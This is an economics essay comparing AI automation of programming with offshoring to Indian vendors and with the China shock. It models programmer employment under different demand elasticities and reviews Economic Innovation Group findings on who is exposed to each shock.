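A client that hires a vendor in Bangalore pays mainly for people's time. Those payments helped create millions of jobs in India and gave Indians money to spend, some of it on American goods. When a client uses an AI model instead, it pays the model's owner, which spends much of the money on computers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. The rest of the income goes to shareholders and a fairly small staff.

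Because the leading AI companies are American, more of the money stays in the United States than with offshoring, and the government can tax it. That does little for programmers who have lost their jobs unless the government uses the tax to help them. The effect on India is closer to the one Samuelson described for the United States, where a country can afford less because others have learned to make what it sells. As clients demand price cuts from Indian vendors, India has to sell more software to buy the same imports.

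### Running the example again

The difference in price changes what happens to programmers in Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg's model of trade in tasks. In the earlier example, a company saved only 15 per cent by moving 30 per cent of its programming tasks abroad. To keep all 100 of its domestic programmers busy, it had to sell 43 per cent more software, which required a price elasticity of demand of about 2.2.

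If AI does the same 30 per cent of tasks at almost no cost, the company saves 30 per cent. It still has to sell 43 per cent more software to keep all 100 programmers, but its price has fallen twice as far as with offshoring, so an elasticity of 1 is enough. Customers then spend the same total as before, and because programmers are now the company's only real cost, that money pays for 100 of them at the old wage.

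In the table below, AI costs 1 per cent as much as a programmer for the same task, and the company passes on its whole saving to customers.

| Share of tasks AI does | Programmers needed, elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 30% | 83 | 100 | 119 |
| 60% | 63 | 99 | 155 |
| 90% | 30 | 92 | 278 |
| 99% | 7 | 50 | 356 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 9 | 87 |
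| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If demand is elastic enough, automation adds programming jobs for a long time and then removes them quickly. At an elasticity of 1.5, the company employs more than three times as many programmers when AI does 99 per cent of the tasks as when it does none, because software has become so cheap that customers buy about 356 times as much. Beyond that point, the price can hardly fall further because the AI itself costs money, but the human share of each program keeps shrinking. When AI does every task, the company needs no programmers, however much software it sells.

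The history of offshoring cannot show where that turning point comes, because offshoring never got near it. Some tasks always cost more to do abroad, so companies always had a reason to keep some programmers at home. AI has no such built-in limit. Whether people keep the last few per cent of tasks depends on what AI systems can do and what clients will trust them to do.

The advantage over offshoring also depends on how much of the saving reaches the customer. If programmers' pay is only half of the company's costs, or if the company keeps half of the saving as profit, the price falls by 15 per cent instead of 30, and the elasticity needed to keep everyone busy goes back up to 2.2. If both are true, it rises to 4.6. Time spent checking the AI's work does not change the elasticity needed. If checking takes a fifth of the time that the tasks used to take, both the labour and the cost of each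 program fall to 76 per cent of their old level, so an elasticity of 1 is still enough.

### How much more software people would buy

Economists have little direct evidence on the elasticity of demand for custom software, which has no standard unit and no list price. The best guide may be what happened in older industries. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock* (2026) cites the economist James Bessen's work on cotton cloth, steel and cars. In each industry, jobs grew for decades while machines took over more of the work, because falling prices brought in many new buyers. Later, when most people had all the cloth or cars they wanted, lower prices added few sales and employment fell. The number of American software developers more than doubled between 2000 and 2019 while better tools made programming cheaper, so software may still be in the growing phase. But the spread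 of smartphones also made developers' work more useful in those years, which would have raised demand even at constant prices.

Revenue at TCS, an Indian vendor, can be used to estimate roughly how much demand for software work rises as its price falls. If contract renewals cut TCS's prices by about 6.5 per cent a year, its 2.4 per cent revenue growth in the year to September 2026 means it sold about 9.5 per cent more work. If clients bought all of that extra work because of the lower price, the elasticity is about 1.4. If growing businesses would have bought 4 per cent more anyway, it is about 0.8. TCS may also have taken some of the work from other vendors, which would make the true figure lower. The elasticity must be above 1 for AI to add programming jobs rather than remove them, so these estimates don't show which will happen.

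Rapid growth in the use of coding agents doesn't show whether demand for programmers will rise. The researchers at OpenAI who double their use every month may be producing far more software, or they may be handing the agents work they used to do themselves. Their use would add to the demand for programmers only if they were producing more software and that software still needed some human work.

### The rival comparison with the China shock

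Many economists think the China shock, the loss of American factory jobs as imports from China surged from the 1990s, is a better precedent for AI than software offshoring. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) reports that the surge levelled off in 2010, but employment and income per head were still lower in the most exposed areas in 2019. Economists had expected displaced workers to move or find other jobs, but many did neither.

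Some writers draw hopeful lessons from this history and others gloomy ones. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The gains will be substantial* that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects substantial gains from AI. Digital Planet's *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* describes a professor's view that AI will do to white-collar cities what imports did to factory towns.

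Adam Ozimek, who had tested Blinder's scores, examined the comparison in June 2026 with Jason Harrison and Nathan Goldschlag at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. They identified the 5 per cent of American workers, about 6 million people, whose industries faced the largest rise in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. They compared these workers with the roughly 27 per cent of the workforce in occupations where AI could halve the time needed for at least half of the tasks.

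| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | Exposed to AI |
|---|---|---|
| No education beyond high school | Most | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| In the best-paid third of workers | About a third | 43% |
| Exposure of the ten most affected areas, compared with the average area | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

These differences matter because the China shock did not hurt everyone exposed to it. Over sixteen years, the lowest-paid third of workers in highly exposed industries lost 1.2 years' worth of their original earnings. The highest-paid third lost almost nothing, because they moved to other companies and industries. Ozimek says in The New Bazaar's *China Shock vs the AI Shock* (2026) that places with many educated workers, such as Raleigh, North Carolina, and San Jose, California, also recovered well. Job losses spread thinly across the country are less likely to hurt local shops and services.

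That is reassuring about the kinds of people who write software, but less so about what other work they could find. A well-paid engineer in a factory exposed to imports could move to an industry that did not compete with them. A programmer who leaves programming would normally look for work in business analysis, management, finance or another office job, and AI is spreading into all of these at once. The interviewer put a similar objection to Ozimek, who replied that educated workers had also adapted better in the Great Recession and when coal mining declined. But those workers also had other professions to move to. The evidence on past workers also covers people who already had jobs, whereas the hiring studies suggest that AI has so far mostly affected people looking for their first one.

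Ozimek and colleagues accept that a faster or larger shock would be worse, but doubt that one is likely. They argue that replacing millions of workers would require far more data centres, which already face political opposition, and that prices of computing equipment are rising at the fastest rate since 1959. If such a shock did happen, they expect interest rates and public spending to help more than they helped factory towns, because the losses would be national, and they expect rapid growth to create other work. They concede that past shocks would then be no guide. Li and Bye estimate that the chips due by the end of 2027 could supply more working hours than all American knowledge workers do now, which weakens the hardware argument. The data centres to house those chips could take longer, and it is still unclear how much of a worker's job AI could do in those hours.

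For employers, AI resembles software offshoring more than it resembles the China shock, in which American manufacturers suddenly faced Chinese competitors charging much less. In remarks quoted by MIT, David Autor, an MIT economist who studies the China shock, says that AI, by contrast, can raise a company's productivity and lower its prices. He thinks this makes AI more attractive to companies but potentially more disruptive to workers. Companies choose to buy AI for their own benefit, just as banks sent programming to Bangalore to save money.

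For Indian vendors, though, AI is closer to the China shock, because it competes with what they sell. Johan Steyn argues in *Algorithm arbitrage is coming for India's outsourcing industry* that their business of moving work to cheaper people is giving way to software that does the work at almost no cost, and that clients' own AI systems may become their main rivals. Steyn cites an HSBC forecast that AI could shrink Indian IT revenue by 8 to 10 per cent over three or four years. That is 2 to 3 per cent a year, slower than the recent decline of about 5 per cent a year in the non-AI revenue of TCS and Infosys, but both companies have so far made up the loss with AI work. Indian software jobs are also concentrated in a few cities such as Bangalore, much as American factory jobs were in manufacturing towns. By Ozimek and colleagues' reasoning, this makes those cities more vulnerable than American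 ones, but their many engineers should help them recover.
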